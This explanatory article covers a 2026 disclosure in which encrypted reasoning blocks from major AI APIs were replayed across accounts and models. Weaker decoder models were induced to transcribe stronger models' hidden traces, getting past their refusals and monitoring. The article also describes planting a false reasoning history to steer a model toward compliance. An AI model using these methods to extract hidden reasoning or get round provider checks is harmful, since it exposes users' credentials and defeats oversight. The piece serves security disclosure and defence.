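# The August 2026 disclosure that weaker AI models could reveal stronger models' hidden reasoning

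## What are encrypted reasoning blocks, and why do AI companies use them?

Many AI models write out working notes before they answer, and the leading AI companies give customers only an encrypted copy of those notes. On 10 August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) showed that a customer could read the notes of a strong OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model without breaking the encryption or stealing a key. The customer could pass the encrypted copy to a weaker model from the same company and get it to write out the notes in plain text.

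A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and produces them one at a time. The companies that run the models, called providers (here OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), charge by the token. An ordinary model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first produces text for its own use. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the model uses this text to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop whatever fails. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the model works through three divisions with remainder before writing its answer, 21. Without the working text, the model would have to get a proof or a bug fix right on the first attempt.

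This working text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It is often longer than the answer. OpenAI says its models' traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Google's *Gemini thinking* includes a sample response to a puzzle about who lives in which house. The puzzle takes up 62 tokens, the reasoning 297 and the answer 171.

Customers reach these models through an API, the interface through which their software sends requests. The API returns the answer and sometimes a reasoning summary, which is a short, readable account of the trace. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary. No setting in Anthropic's API returns the trace itself, and the company's newer models include a summary only if the customer asks for one. OpenAI and Google also supply summaries only on request. All three companies bill for the full trace, although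 customers cannot read it.

### Why providers withhold the trace

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models switched to returning a summary with an encrypted copy of the full text, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). OpenAI hid the reasoning from the start. When it launched o1, its first reasoning model, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for misbehaviour (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). The developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training their models on OpenAI's reasoning, and was unhappy with the decision to hide it.

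Training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another is called distillation. Usually the knowledge passes from a large model to a smaller "student", according to ASIS International. This is not improper in itself. According to a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, but a competitor can use the method to acquire another company's capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. The competitor doesn't need access to the model's internals, because it can send many questions through the API and train its own model on the replies. Google has complained of one campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

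Traces are attractive to collect in this way because they contain the steps as well as the result. Panfilov and colleagues say traces are far more detailed than the visible answer and are liable to expose a developer's training techniques. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accuses Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, of trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces.

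Anthropic also gives a safety argument. Its customer support article *Preserved thinking* says that a model trained on stolen reasoning can gain abilities without the original developer's safeguards, such as those against cyberattacks and weapons development. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* likewise treated distillation as a safety issue and linked the protection of exact traces to cyber safety. Both companies have a stake in these claims because secrecy also serves their business, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each motive matters.

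Withholding the reasoning trace also limits who sees material that the provider wants to keep out of answers. A model may go over dangerous details in its trace and then decline to give them, or copy private data from a file into it.

OpenAI's remaining reason for hiding traces was that it did not want to train them to comply with company policy or to please users. A model rewarded for polite, compliant traces may learn to write them without changing its behaviour, and anyone monitoring the traces for signs of manipulation would then lose that evidence. But without such training, traces will sometimes be unfit to show users, so OpenAI hid them rather than display "unaligned" traces, meaning ones not shaped to its rules.

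Evidence that monitoring is valuable has grown since then. OpenAI wrote in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that watching traces for misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. But the companies have not always followed the rule against training on traces. The AI safety group Redwood Research reports in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that in some training runs for recent OpenAI models, the automated graders that scored the model's work could see its trace. Anthropic had made the same mistake. Hiding traces from customers does not prevent this, because the companies run the graders internally.

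### Why the hidden trace goes to the customer at all

Providers send customers the model's reasoning trace in encrypted form, rather than withholding it, because the model keeps no memory between requests. Each request must include everything the model should know about the conversation. The customer's software can resend the earlier questions and answers, but the model may also need the trace. Encryption lets the software resend the trace without the customer being able to read it.

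The need is greatest when a model uses tools. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* gives the example of a user who asks for the status of flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, a taxi two hours before departure. The model first requests a flight lookup. The customer's software runs the lookup, finds that the flight is delayed until noon, and sends this result in a new request. The model then orders a taxi for 10 a.m. The model does not work on the problem between the two requests. Google Cloud compares the encrypted trace to a "save state" from which the reasoning can resume, and its Gemini 3 models return an error if a required trace is missing. Coding agents depend on this constantly because they run a model in a loop of such steps.

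Somebody has to keep the trace in the meantime, and it can be either side.

The provider can store the conversation, including the reasoning trace. The customer's software then sends only a reference number for the previous response, and the provider's servers look up the rest. Google's *Interactions API* works this way unless the customer turns storage off, and customers on the paid tier can retrieve past interactions for 55 days. OpenAI offers a similar arrangement. In *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that OpenAI promoted this interface so hard because it lets customers benefit from traces they never see.

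Zero data retention is for customers, such as firms that handle confidential records, that may want no copy of their conversations on anyone else's servers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company does not retain prompts or responses after processing a request. For these customers, OpenAI treats the storage setting as off even when a request tries to turn it on. Because the provider has no stored conversation in which to look up the reasoning trace, it encrypts the trace, returns it with the answer, and relies on the customer's software to send it back. This unreadable string is the encrypted reasoning block. Besides protecting privacy, customer-side storage saves the provider the cost of keeping traces for every open conversation. Anthropic and Google routinely attach encrypted blocks to their models' reasoning.

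Websites face the same choice with cookies, the small pieces of data that a site stores in a visitor's browser. An online shop can keep each visitor's basket in its own database and put only a reference number in the cookie. Or it can encrypt the basket's contents, store them in the cookie, and keep only the key. The browser sends the cookie back with each request, and the shop decrypts it to recover the basket. An encrypted reasoning block works like the second kind of cookie, but holds a reasoning trace instead of a basket.

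A provider that stores reasoning traces itself has to guard them, but it can delete them and check who is asking before it retrieves one. When the customer stores them instead, copies end up in the customer's logs, backups and shared folders, where the provider cannot delete them. Keeping the reasoning hidden then depends entirely on the encryption and on what the provider checks when a block is sent back.

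### What the encryption guarantees

Ordinary encryption scrambles text with a secret key so that only someone with the key can recover it. Authenticated encryption also detects tampering. The provider's server uses the key to compute a short code, called a tag, from the scrambled text and attaches it to the block. When the block comes back, the server computes the tag again. If anyone has altered even one character, the two tags will not match and the server can reject the block. A customer without the key cannot work out a matching tag, so they cannot forge or edit a block without detection.

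The test is needed because the server decrypts the returned block and places the text in the model's input as the model's own earlier reasoning. A customer who could rewrite that text could plant conclusions in it and steer what the model does next.

No provider had published a detailed description of its scheme by July 2026, according to Panfilov and colleagues, so outsiders have had to infer the design from how the blocks behave. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green tested blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic. The blocks grew when the model reasoned for longer, and tampering with their protected parts always produced an error, as expected with authenticated encryption. (Anthropic calls its block a "signature", but Green found no digital signature in it.) However, the servers accepted an old block when Green sent it back unaltered, even in a different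 session (a separate conversation or agent run) and even from a different account.

A matching tag proves that the provider made the block and that nobody has changed it since, but not who is submitting it, in which conversation, or to which model. Authenticated encryption is therefore working as designed when a copied block passes the check. In the online shop, a thief who copies another visitor's cookie can submit it without decrypting it. The tag matches, so the shop decrypts the cookie and displays that visitor's basket.

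A designer can prevent this through binding, which means including details such as the customer's account, the conversation and the model in the calculation of the tag. The block then fails the test anywhere else. The blocks of August 2026 mostly lacked binding, which made the attack possible. Green inferred from the cross-account result that each provider probably used one global key for all customers' reasoning. A shared key is a particular concern for zero-retention customers because, although the provider keeps no copy of their traces, the key can decrypt them along with everyone else's.

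### Who can read what

In one of OpenAI's examples for developers, the customer first asks the model to inspect a software repository and identify the likely bug, then in a second request asks it to patch the bug and explain the change. The table shows that conversation with storage off and summaries on.

| Step | What the customer can read | What the provider can read |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's software sends the first request | The question and the code | The question and the code |
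| The model writes its trace, then its answer | Nothing yet | The trace and the answer |
| The provider returns the answer, a summary and an encrypted block | The answer, the summary and the number of tokens in the trace | Nothing once processing ends; it keeps the key |
| The customer's software sends the second request, with the earlier messages and the unaltered block | Everything except the contents of the block | Everything, since its server decrypts the block |
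| The model reads its first trace, writes a second one and produces the patch | Nothing yet | Both traces and the patch |
| The provider returns the patch, a summary and a second block | The patch and the summary | Nothing once processing ends; it keeps the key |

The server decrypts the scrambled string before passing it to the model, so the model receives the old reasoning trace as ordinary text and can repeat it.

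By the end of the session, the customer's machine holds two encrypted blocks that the customer can't decrypt. If a developer posts the session log online, perhaps to ask for help with the bug, the log will include both blocks. The developer can search the visible text for passwords and names beforehand, but can't search the blocks. Anthropic warns that they can contain private information that someone inspecting the transcript won't see.

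## Who found the weakness, and how was it reported?

The weakness became public in two stages, about ten weeks apart. In May 2026 Matthew Green told OpenAI and Anthropic that their servers accepted reasoning blocks from other sessions and accounts. He wrote about it publicly after they did not fix it. That summer Panfilov and colleagues found a way to read the blocks' contents. They also told the companies before publishing on 10 August, and by then their method had stopped working.

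### A weekend project

Green teaches at Johns Hopkins University and has designed and analysed cryptography for wireless networks, payment systems and digital content protection, according to the profile beside *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026), a later post on the same blog. Green came across the reasoning blocks by accident while connecting OpenClaw, an AI agent program, to Claude. An error message mentioned a signature in a "thinking" block, and Green wanted to know why a model's reasoning would need one. *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, published on 29 May, describes the weekend that followed, which involved about twenty hours of work and five million tokens on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At one point Green had to upload pictures of a driving licence to OpenAI's site for vetted security researchers before continuing with Codex.

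When tampering failed, Green tried replay, which means sending an unaltered block back in a different setting. Both companies let through replays across sessions and accounts. OpenAI's servers also accepted a block that a different OpenAI model had produced, but the Claude models "got fussy about this", Green wrote. In July, however, Panfilov and colleagues found that every Claude model they tried could use the others' blocks, except for Fable 5's, which only Fable 5 could use. Green may have tried different combinations, or Anthropic may have changed its checks in between.

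Green inferred a single global key from these results. That is a likely explanation, but a provider with many keys could have produced the same results. According to Panfilov and colleagues, a block can include a label for the key that encrypted it, and the provider could use that label to find the right key no matter who sent the block. Either way, neither company had bound its blocks to an account.

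When the server accepted a block, it had probably decrypted it, but the model could still have ignored the text. In most of Green's trials, the text had no apparent effect on the new session, but occasionally it did. In the example Green published, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in a session on one account. When Green replayed the block in a new session on a different account, the model produced the same number, although Green hadn't asked for it there. A model is very unlikely to guess all nine digits correctly, so the replayed reasoning had almost certainly influenced the new session.

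Green tried to extract the contents of the encrypted reasoning blocks on demand, but couldn't. Green had one session think about a secret it was told not to reveal, then replayed the block in a second session that had been coaxed to reveal everything. The second session mostly followed the first session's instructions. Green remained convinced that some wording would work, and published partly so that someone else could look for it. Green had also supplied the secrets in these tests rather than taking them from a stranger, and conceded that the result might show only that a model's encrypted reasoning includes things it would have written openly.

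Fabricated answers caused more trouble. When Green looked for the companies' own hidden instructions, GPT and Claude models both produced plausible ones, although Green concluded that neither company adds any when a customer uses the API. Anyone who got a model to write out a hidden trace would need a way to tell it from a fabricated one.

Green also found that the amount of reasoning a model does can reveal information about a secret, even if nobody can read the reasoning.

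Green advised making blocks useless in any other session or account before anyone found a serious use for them, though Green couldn't say what that use would be. Green also warned customers that if an outsider can slip a block into the conversation of a chatbot that runs on one of these APIs, the model may start to behave unpredictably.

### What the companies replied in May

Green sent both findings to OpenAI and Anthropic through their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. According to Green's post, OpenAI said the report could not be reproduced. Green sent the scripts behind the experiments, "but too late". Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in either finding but might change its documentation to tell application developers to be more careful. Green thought this decision was fine, except that it relied on application developers, and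 took the two replies as permission to publish.

Green wrote that OpenClaw had been installed the week before. If that's right, the companies had only days to look at the reports.

Panfilov and colleagues later gave a shorter account that differs from Green's. They quote Green as saying that the providers recognised no security implications in the findings, without distinguishing between the companies. The quoted words do not appear in Green's post, though they may come from a private exchange. The closest sentence in the post is about Anthropic alone, and it also mentions the possible change in the documentation, which the later account omits. According to Green, OpenAI never assessed how serious the problem was. Green tested and reported to only those two companies, not Google, so it would be wrong to conclude that all three had heard the warning and dismissed it.

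Anthropic's reply was easier to defend in May than it is now. Green had no reliable way of reading a block and said so, and the published example of a leak came from an OpenAI model. OpenAI had more evidence, because a number had passed from one account to another inside an encrypted block. That is most of what an attacker would need to read other people's reasoning, but it didn't happen reliably, which may also be why OpenAI could not reproduce the report. An occasional effect is easy to miss in a few tries. But the servers reliably accepted blocks from other accounts, and that alone would have justified a closer look.

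### The August team

Eight researchers worked on the problem. Alexander Panfilov, David Schmotz and Ilia Shumailov contributed equally and rolled dice to decide the order of their names. Ameya Prabhu, Jonas Geiping and Maksym Andriushchenko supervised the work, and the other two researchers were Luca Beurer-Kellner and Joachim Schaeffer. The eight were affiliated with seven institutions, according to *Stolen valor*, a report on the paper in the trade publication The Stack.

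The project was centred on the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German AI research institute where five of the eight authors work. Those five also hold posts at the Tübingen AI Center, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the University of Tübingen. Panfilov and Schaeffer are at MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers. The other two authors work for companies, Shumailov for the AI Sequrity Company and Beurer-Kellner for Snyk, which sells software security tools.

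The team tested the three companies' APIs in early July 2026. Green had already tried two of them, but not Google's. The team's main advance on Green's work was to have a weaker model write out the hidden reasoning. They spent about $30,000 on API use for the whole study, which included controlled tests on mathematics and programming problems and decoding 315,320 blocks from session logs that other people had posted online. This is a small budget for AI research, and the team had no inside access to any of the companies.

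Other people were also trying to extract models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, dates the first activity in a campaign to extract its models' reasoning to the first week of July. After the August paper came out, many researchers shared reports of similar techniques, according to Beurer-Kellner's account on Snyk's research site, written on behalf of Panfilov and colleagues. It isn't clear from the public record who was first to read a block reliably.

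### Disclosure before publication

Security researchers usually tell a company about a flaw privately and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. Panfilov and colleagues sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the full technical details and early results from their scan of public logs. They also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. The logs came from Hugging Face and GitHub. Microsoft owns GitHub, which is probably why the researchers informed it.

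Panfilov and colleagues do not say in their account of the disclosure when these messages were sent. They ran their tests in early July and published on 10 August, so the companies probably had at most five weeks' notice. All three acknowledged the report, and the team then found that the same attacks no longer worked.

The companies had much stronger evidence in August than in May. Green had described an occasional leak and suspected that something worse was possible, while the August team had a repeatable method and a count of real passwords and keys. The team could also show that competitors might copy the reasoning of the companies' best models, which threatened the companies' business as well as their customers' privacy. In the Snyk account by Panfilov and colleagues, Beurer-Kellner takes the quick response as proof that the problem was critical. The response suggests that the companies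 took the report seriously, but either threat gave them reason to act, so the speed of the repair doesn't show which one worried them.

Panfilov and colleagues waited for the repair before publishing, and they acknowledge that nobody outside could repeat the main experiments once the companies had changed their systems. Outsiders who want to check the results have to rely on the team's records, or on those of anyone who used a similar method before the change. Waiting still seems justified, because if the team had published while the method worked, anyone could have used it on the same public logs.

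### Handling other people's secrets

The scan of public logs raised an ethical problem that Green's experiments had not. The people who posted the logs had chosen to share only the visible text, but the team had to decode the encrypted blocks to find out whether they held private material. They found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials (secrets such as passwords and API keys).

Panfilov and colleagues say they did this work in an isolated, secure environment. An AI model sorted the recovered text into categories, and the team deleted the secrets as soon as it had the totals. The isolation can't have covered every step, because only the providers can decrypt a block. The team had to send each block back through a provider's API and receive the decoded text the same way.

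The deletion also had exceptions, since the paper includes excerpts from decoded sessions. One shows partly masked API keys. Another contains a full set of passport and payment details for a fictional person invented for a benchmark that tests AI agents.

The team gave its preliminary findings to the providers and the sites hosting the logs so that they could reduce the immediate risk to the people affected. This makes sense for a large scan, because a host can remove a file or contact its owner, while researchers can't always tell whose key is in a log. But it relied on companies that might not pass the warnings on. In their discussion of ethics, Panfilov and colleagues do not mention asking the people who had posted the logs for consent, or a review by an ethics board. Getting consent in advance from everyone behind 6,708 sessions would have been impractical. A smaller sample would have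 exposed fewer secrets, but it would also have given a less precise estimate of how common the leaks were.

The paper appeared on 10 August. The next day Green added a note to the top of *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, with links to the team's work. Green wrote that researchers "from all over Europe" had taken inspiration from the post and turned it into "a real working attack".

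## How could a weaker model reveal a stronger model's reasoning?

The attack worked because the provider's servers accepted an encrypted block outside the setting it came from, and at least one model that could use the block would copy out its contents. In the online shop, the first flaw alone is enough, because the shop displays the basket to whoever presents the cookie. An AI provider passes the trace only to a model, so an attacker still has to get the text back out of the model. Green had no reliable way of doing that in May, but Panfilov and colleagues found one.

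### A worked example

On Snyk's research site, Panfilov and colleagues illustrate the method with a factoring problem. A customer asks Claude Opus 4.8, a strong Anthropic model, for the largest prime divisor of 8139881. In its trace, the model tries 3, 7, 11, 13 and so on until it finds that 1627 divides the number. It then answers 5003, because 8139881 = 1627 × 5003.

The customer can read the question and the answer, but receives the attempted divisions only as a block of 36,180 encrypted characters. If the conversation continues, Anthropic's server decrypts the block and passes Opus 4.8 its earlier divisions as plain text.

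Suppose the customer instead opens a new session with Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, and sends it the block. The customer still can't read the block, but Anthropic's server decrypts it and passes the divisions to Haiku as though Haiku had written them. The customer then gets Haiku to copy them into its answer, where the customer can read them in plain text. Opus 4.8 is the source model here because it produced the trace, and Haiku 4.5 is the decoder model because it writes the trace out. Opus 4.8 can't refuse because it takes no part in the second session.

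The published diagram simplifies by giving the block and the recovered text the same length. A real block would normally be at least a third longer than its contents, because writing encrypted data in ordinary letters and digits takes four characters for every three bytes.

### Why the encryption held

In this example, Anthropic's server does the decrypting and the customer never learns the key, so a longer key or a better cipher would have made no difference. The block also passes the server's check for tampering because nobody has altered it.

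The provider encrypts the reasoning but leaves the answer readable, and a model that receives the reasoning as input can repeat it in its answer. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted reasoning can never be more than "semi-hidden", because whichever model the customer asks must be able to read it.

Panfilov and colleagues call the weaker model a "decryption oracle", the cryptographic term for a system that decrypts messages for someone without the key. Strictly speaking, the model was only half of the oracle, because the server decrypted the block and the model then disclosed the text. The provider could have stopped the attack at either point. An ordinary oracle can return decrypted text exactly, but a language model reproduces it one token at a time and may make mistakes, so the team had to check its copies.

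OpenAI similarly said that the operators of the separate July campaign against its models had not broken its encryption or compromised a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the company then fixed a bug that let users take encrypted data from one conversation and decrypt it in another. "Bypass" is a fair word for this because OpenAI's own server decrypted the data and gave users the plain text.

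### Where a copied block would work

AWS's *Thinking encryption*, which covers Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, gives some idea of what the servers checked. It says the encrypted field is used to verify that the blocks "were generated by Claude". A block that a customer copied from someone else would pass that test.

Panfilov and colleagues call a block's ability to work outside its original setting "reasoning compatibility". They divide it into compatibility across sessions, users and models. Each type has a legitimate use and a risk.

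**Across sessions.** A customer can send blocks back in a different order or reuse a block from an old conversation in a new one. Developers have good reason to want some of this freedom, because a long agent run can outgrow the amount of text a model can take in at once, and their software then trims or edits earlier messages. If a block were valid only after exactly the same messages, every such edit would make the later blocks useless. For some accounts, Anthropic now returns an error if anything before a block has changed, and customers can avoid the error by dropping the affected blocks.

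An attacker can't edit a block, but can give the model a false history by moving a genuine one into a conversation where it doesn't belong. The model will treat the block as its own earlier thinking. For example, an attacker could take reasoning in which a model agreed to help with something harmless and put it in the middle of a harmful request, as if the model had already decided to comply.

A block from one customer's session also works in another customer's session. The best argument for allowing this is that long research runs can be expensive to repeat, and someone who wants to continue a run by a colleague or a published run by a stranger may need the model's earlier reasoning to pick up where it stopped. But this also lets anyone who obtains a stranger's block have it decoded. An attacker can also publish a session containing a harmful block and wait for someone to resume it.

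Providers could probably have let customers store blocks without making the blocks portable across users, although Panfilov and colleagues infer otherwise. A customer will normally send a stored block back from the same account, so the provider could check the account without storing any reasoning itself. The team later makes much the same point, saying it is unclear why the providers did not include a user or conversation identifier in the block. Resuming other people's runs is a real but narrow use, and it seems unlikely to be why providers left every customer's blocks usable by every other customer. An oversight seems more likely, although none of the providers has published enough about its design to settle the question.

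One model can continue from another model's reasoning, and developers use this to save money. TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* describes a developer who sends a difficult question to Opus 4.8 and then has Haiku do the formatting. Providers may also move a request from one model to another automatically. Without compatibility across models, the second model would not have the first one's reasoning.

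Google intended and advertised compatibility across models, unlike compatibility across users. Announcing a guide to its Interactions API, Philipp Schmid told developers to "switch models mid-session and just pass the old thought blocks". The risk is that the customer chooses which model reads the trace, and an attacker will choose the one most likely to reveal it.

TechTalks attributes all of this to a single encryption key shared by a provider's models, which is likely but unconfirmed. Even with one key, a provider could include the customer's account in each block, so that a developer could switch from Opus to Haiku but nobody else could use the block.

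The paper presents the three forms of compatibility in order of increasing permissiveness, with each one enabling a broader class of attacks. Which forms an attacker needs depends on the target. A company that wants to copy Opus 4.8's reasoning can generate the blocks in its own account, so it needs compatibility across sessions and models but not across users. Someone looking for passwords in public logs needs compatibility across users but may not need it across models, because some of the logs come from weak models that can be induced to write out their own reasoning. A provider that tied blocks only to accounts would therefore have protected the logs but not its models' reasoning, and one that tied them only to models would have left the weak models' logs exposed.

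### Why the weaker models were easier to use

Compatibility across models mattered much more because some models in a family guarded reasoning less well than others. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the companies trained their strong models heavily to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning. They also filtered requests to these models and checked the answers for passages of the reasoning trace. Models designed for speed and low cost often lacked comparable defences.

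A company that set each model's defences by the value of that model's own reasoning would protect its small, cheap models lightly, because few competitors would bother to steal their reasoning. This makes sense as long as each model receives only its own traces. Once Haiku 4.5 could receive a trace from Opus 4.8, the secrecy of Opus's reasoning also depended on Haiku's defences.

The gap also helped an attacker avoid notice. Opus 4.8 received only an ordinary question, such as a request to factor a number, with nothing in it to refuse or report, while the suspicious request went to Haiku. If the block came from a public log, the attacker didn't have to contact Opus 4.8 at all. A company that watched for theft only at its strongest models could therefore have missed the whole operation.

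Some decoder models were harder to induce than others.

Panfilov and colleagues say that attacking a strong model directly was possible but more difficult. Later figures from OpenAI suggest that strong models vary a great deal in how well they resist. In an internal test, OpenAI tried to extract its models' reasoning from earlier in a conversation, and succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI published these figures in November, and both models are newer than those in the July tests, so the figures don't show how well GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 4.8 would have resisted. But the result for GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models, makes it unsafe to assume that strong models generally refuse.

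The July campaign also suggests that extraction may not have required a weaker model. Johnson says the operators copied encrypted reasoning out of one conversation and asked the model to transcribe it in another, but doesn't mention a weaker model. Extraction could be attempted because the servers accepted copied blocks, and the uneven safeguards probably made it easy and repeatable.

### Which models were affected

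Panfilov and colleagues ran their controlled tests through the Anthropic and OpenAI APIs and Google AI Studio, Google's site for developers. For each provider, they looked for the weakest model that could use the other models' blocks and be induced to write them out. The table shows the situation in early July 2026, and its second column lists the models whose reasoning the team recovered in a test on programming problems.

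| Provider | Source models | Decoder model | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5; Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 and 5; Opus 4.6 and 4.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Fable 5's blocks worked only with Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini each worked only with their own blocks |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite, Robotics 1.6 | Gemini Robotics 1.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did not work with blocks from the older 2.5 series |

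The source models include the decoder models because each decoder could also write out its own earlier reasoning. The list is incomplete. For example, the team also decoded blocks in public logs from GPT-5.2 Codex, an OpenAI coding model outside the controlled tests.

Blocks did not always work across a provider's models, although the paper's abstract calls them "fully compatible and interchangeable". For each provider, the team tested blocks from each of six models on all six, including the model that had produced them. All 36 combinations worked at Google, 31 at Anthropic and 21 at OpenAI. A combination counted as working if the receiving model responded to the replayed reasoning, so a failure could mean either that the server rejected the block or that it accepted the block but the model didn't use it.

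All five failures among Anthropic's models involved Fable 5's blocks. An attacker who wanted that model's reasoning would have had to extract it from Fable 5 itself, a harder task that the decoder models had made unnecessary elsewhere. It is not clear whether Anthropic intended this. Some providers' blocks carry a label naming the model that produced them, so a server could have compared the label with the model in the new request. Anthropic might also have given Fable 5 a separate key or a different format. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a provider could keep one model's blocks away from its other models even before the August disclosure.

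At OpenAI, the restriction depended on which model received the block. The three GPT-5.6 models could use blocks from all six models in the test, while the three older models could use only their own. This ruled out o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which might otherwise have been obvious choices because they were small, as decoders for newer models. It didn't protect GPT-5.6 Sol, because Luna, the least capable model in the same series, could read Sol's blocks.

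Google had no such restriction among the six models in the main comparison. The team chose Gemini Robotics 1.6 because it could handle blocks from both the 2.5 and 3 series. A company reviewing its defences could easily have overlooked a robotics model as a way to reveal Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning. To protect the reasoning of its best model, each company had to consider every model that could read it, including old and specialised ones.

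Neither Green's May tests nor the July test is a good basis for saying that Anthropic or OpenAI was generally more careful than the other. Anthropic looked stricter in May, but in July more combinations worked at Anthropic than at OpenAI. OpenAI's July total was low because half of its models in that test were older.

The team did not test other providers. Johnson reports that, according to OpenAI, other AI models have the same vulnerability.

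### What an attacker could not reach

The weakness let an ordinary API customer read blocks and do very little else. Panfilov and colleagues assume an attacker with no inside access, no view of what happens on the provider's servers and no copy of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. A successful attack provided none of these. The attacker gained only text that a model had written, and could not use it to get into the company's systems.

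An attacker using a decoder model did not obtain the provider's key, so they had to send every block through the provider's API and pay for each request. Someone with a stolen key could decrypt any number of blocks on their own computer without the provider knowing, and could keep decrypting old blocks after the provider changed the key. The provider could see a decoder model's traffic and could stop it by changing what its servers accepted. Blocks that nobody had decoded by then became unreadable again, at least by this method. Because each provider has its own keys, a decoder model worked only on blocks from its own company, so Haiku 4.5 could not decode a block from GPT-5.6 Sol.

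The attacker also needed to have the block already, and could not use a person's name or account number to retrieve their conversations. Most people who use AI through a chat site never receive a block. *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* explains that ChatGPT shows its users a summary and keeps the full trace on the server. API customers who let the provider store their conversations don't receive a block either, only a reference number.

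That left blocks from the attacker's own sessions, blocks published by other people, and blocks the attacker had intercepted or otherwise stolen. The last kind could come from a stolen laptop or a badly secured company server. The thief would already have the visible conversation, and the weakness would also expose the model's trace.

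## Was the recovered text the real reasoning, and what did it show?

Only the providers have the original traces, so nobody else could compare the recovered text with them. Green had found in May that the models readily make up plausible text when a user asks for something hidden, and a decoder model might have been doing the same. Panfilov and colleagues could see only the length of each original, so they used that as their main check.

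### The length test

The team treated the number of reasoning tokens billed to the customer as exact. They recorded this number for each source model on 120 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. A decoder model then wrote out each trace, and the team fed that text to the source model as ordinary input to count its tokens. Both counts had to come from the same model because models split text into tokens differently.

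The experiment covered 17 source models and about 2,040 traces. On Snyk's research site, Panfilov and colleagues report the length of the recovered text divided by the billed length. The median ratio was 1.00 for all three providers, and 82% to 89% of the recovered traces were within 5% of the billed length. The recovered text was also about five times as long as the summary the provider shows the customer.

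Suppose a provider bills a customer for 4,000 reasoning tokens. The table shows examples of what a decoder model might write and how each would score.

| What the decoder model writes | Tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 4,000 | 1.00 |
| A copy with the number 1627 changed to 1637 | 4,000 | 1.00 |
| A copy that skips 150 tokens and adds 150 invented ones | 4,000 | 1.00 |
| A copy that skips 150 tokens | 3,850 | 0.96 |
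| A copy that stops halfway | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| A summary of typical length | 800 | 0.20 |

The test detects the half-finished copy and the summary. It would probably detect an invented trace too, because the billed count comes from the first session and nothing obvious would make the decoder model stop near 4,000. Luck could explain one match, but not plausibly more than 1,600 on traces of different lengths. A paraphrase is harder to rule out in a single case, but paraphrases tend to run long on some problems and short on others, and the results cluster too tightly for that.

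But the first four rows all pass, and only one is an exact copy. Changing 1627 to 1637 makes the factoring of 8139881 wrong without changing the length. The test would also miss a decoder model that corrected the source model's mistakes as it copied, which is a worry for anyone reading the traces to learn how models go wrong.

The experiment had a limit of 12,000 tokens, and traces that reached it cluster there in the team's chart. It therefore provides little evidence about the much longer traces that models can produce on hard problems. With OpenAI's models, the team sometimes made several attempts at a block and kept the best one. If they chose by length, that selection explains some of the agreement for those models.

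Better evidence about the exact wording comes from the public session logs. In logs from real users, the team found 704 API keys and other private details in the traces that decoder models recovered from encrypted blocks, and 640 of them also appear in the visible part of the same log. Panfilov and colleagues report this as a privacy finding, but it is also evidence that the decoders copied the text accurately. If the team sent the decoder only the block, as in their published example, the decoder could hardly have matched a long random string in the log without reading the block correctly.

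The other 64 items are harder to interpret. The team suggests that the source model drew on its stored memory or that the user scrubbed the visible text before posting it, and either could explain many of them. But a decoder model that got one character of a key wrong would also produce an item that appears nowhere else in the log.

In the paper, the team calls the weaker models "fuzzy" decoders and says it can't fully verify every token without the originals. The account on Snyk's site makes a stronger claim, that the recovered text "can be treated as the original". That seems fair for the general content of a trace that passes the length test, but too strong for any single word or number in it.

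### What a summary left out

According to the same account, other researchers used the decoded traces to check long-standing guesses about how the leading models reason. Until then, they had mostly inferred this from summaries, which turned out to be unreliable.

The clearest example comes from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. In Problem 14 from 2025, contestants had to find the smallest possible total of the distances from one point to the five corners of a given pentagon. That total is 38 + 19√3, and contestants add the three whole numbers in it to get their answer, 60.

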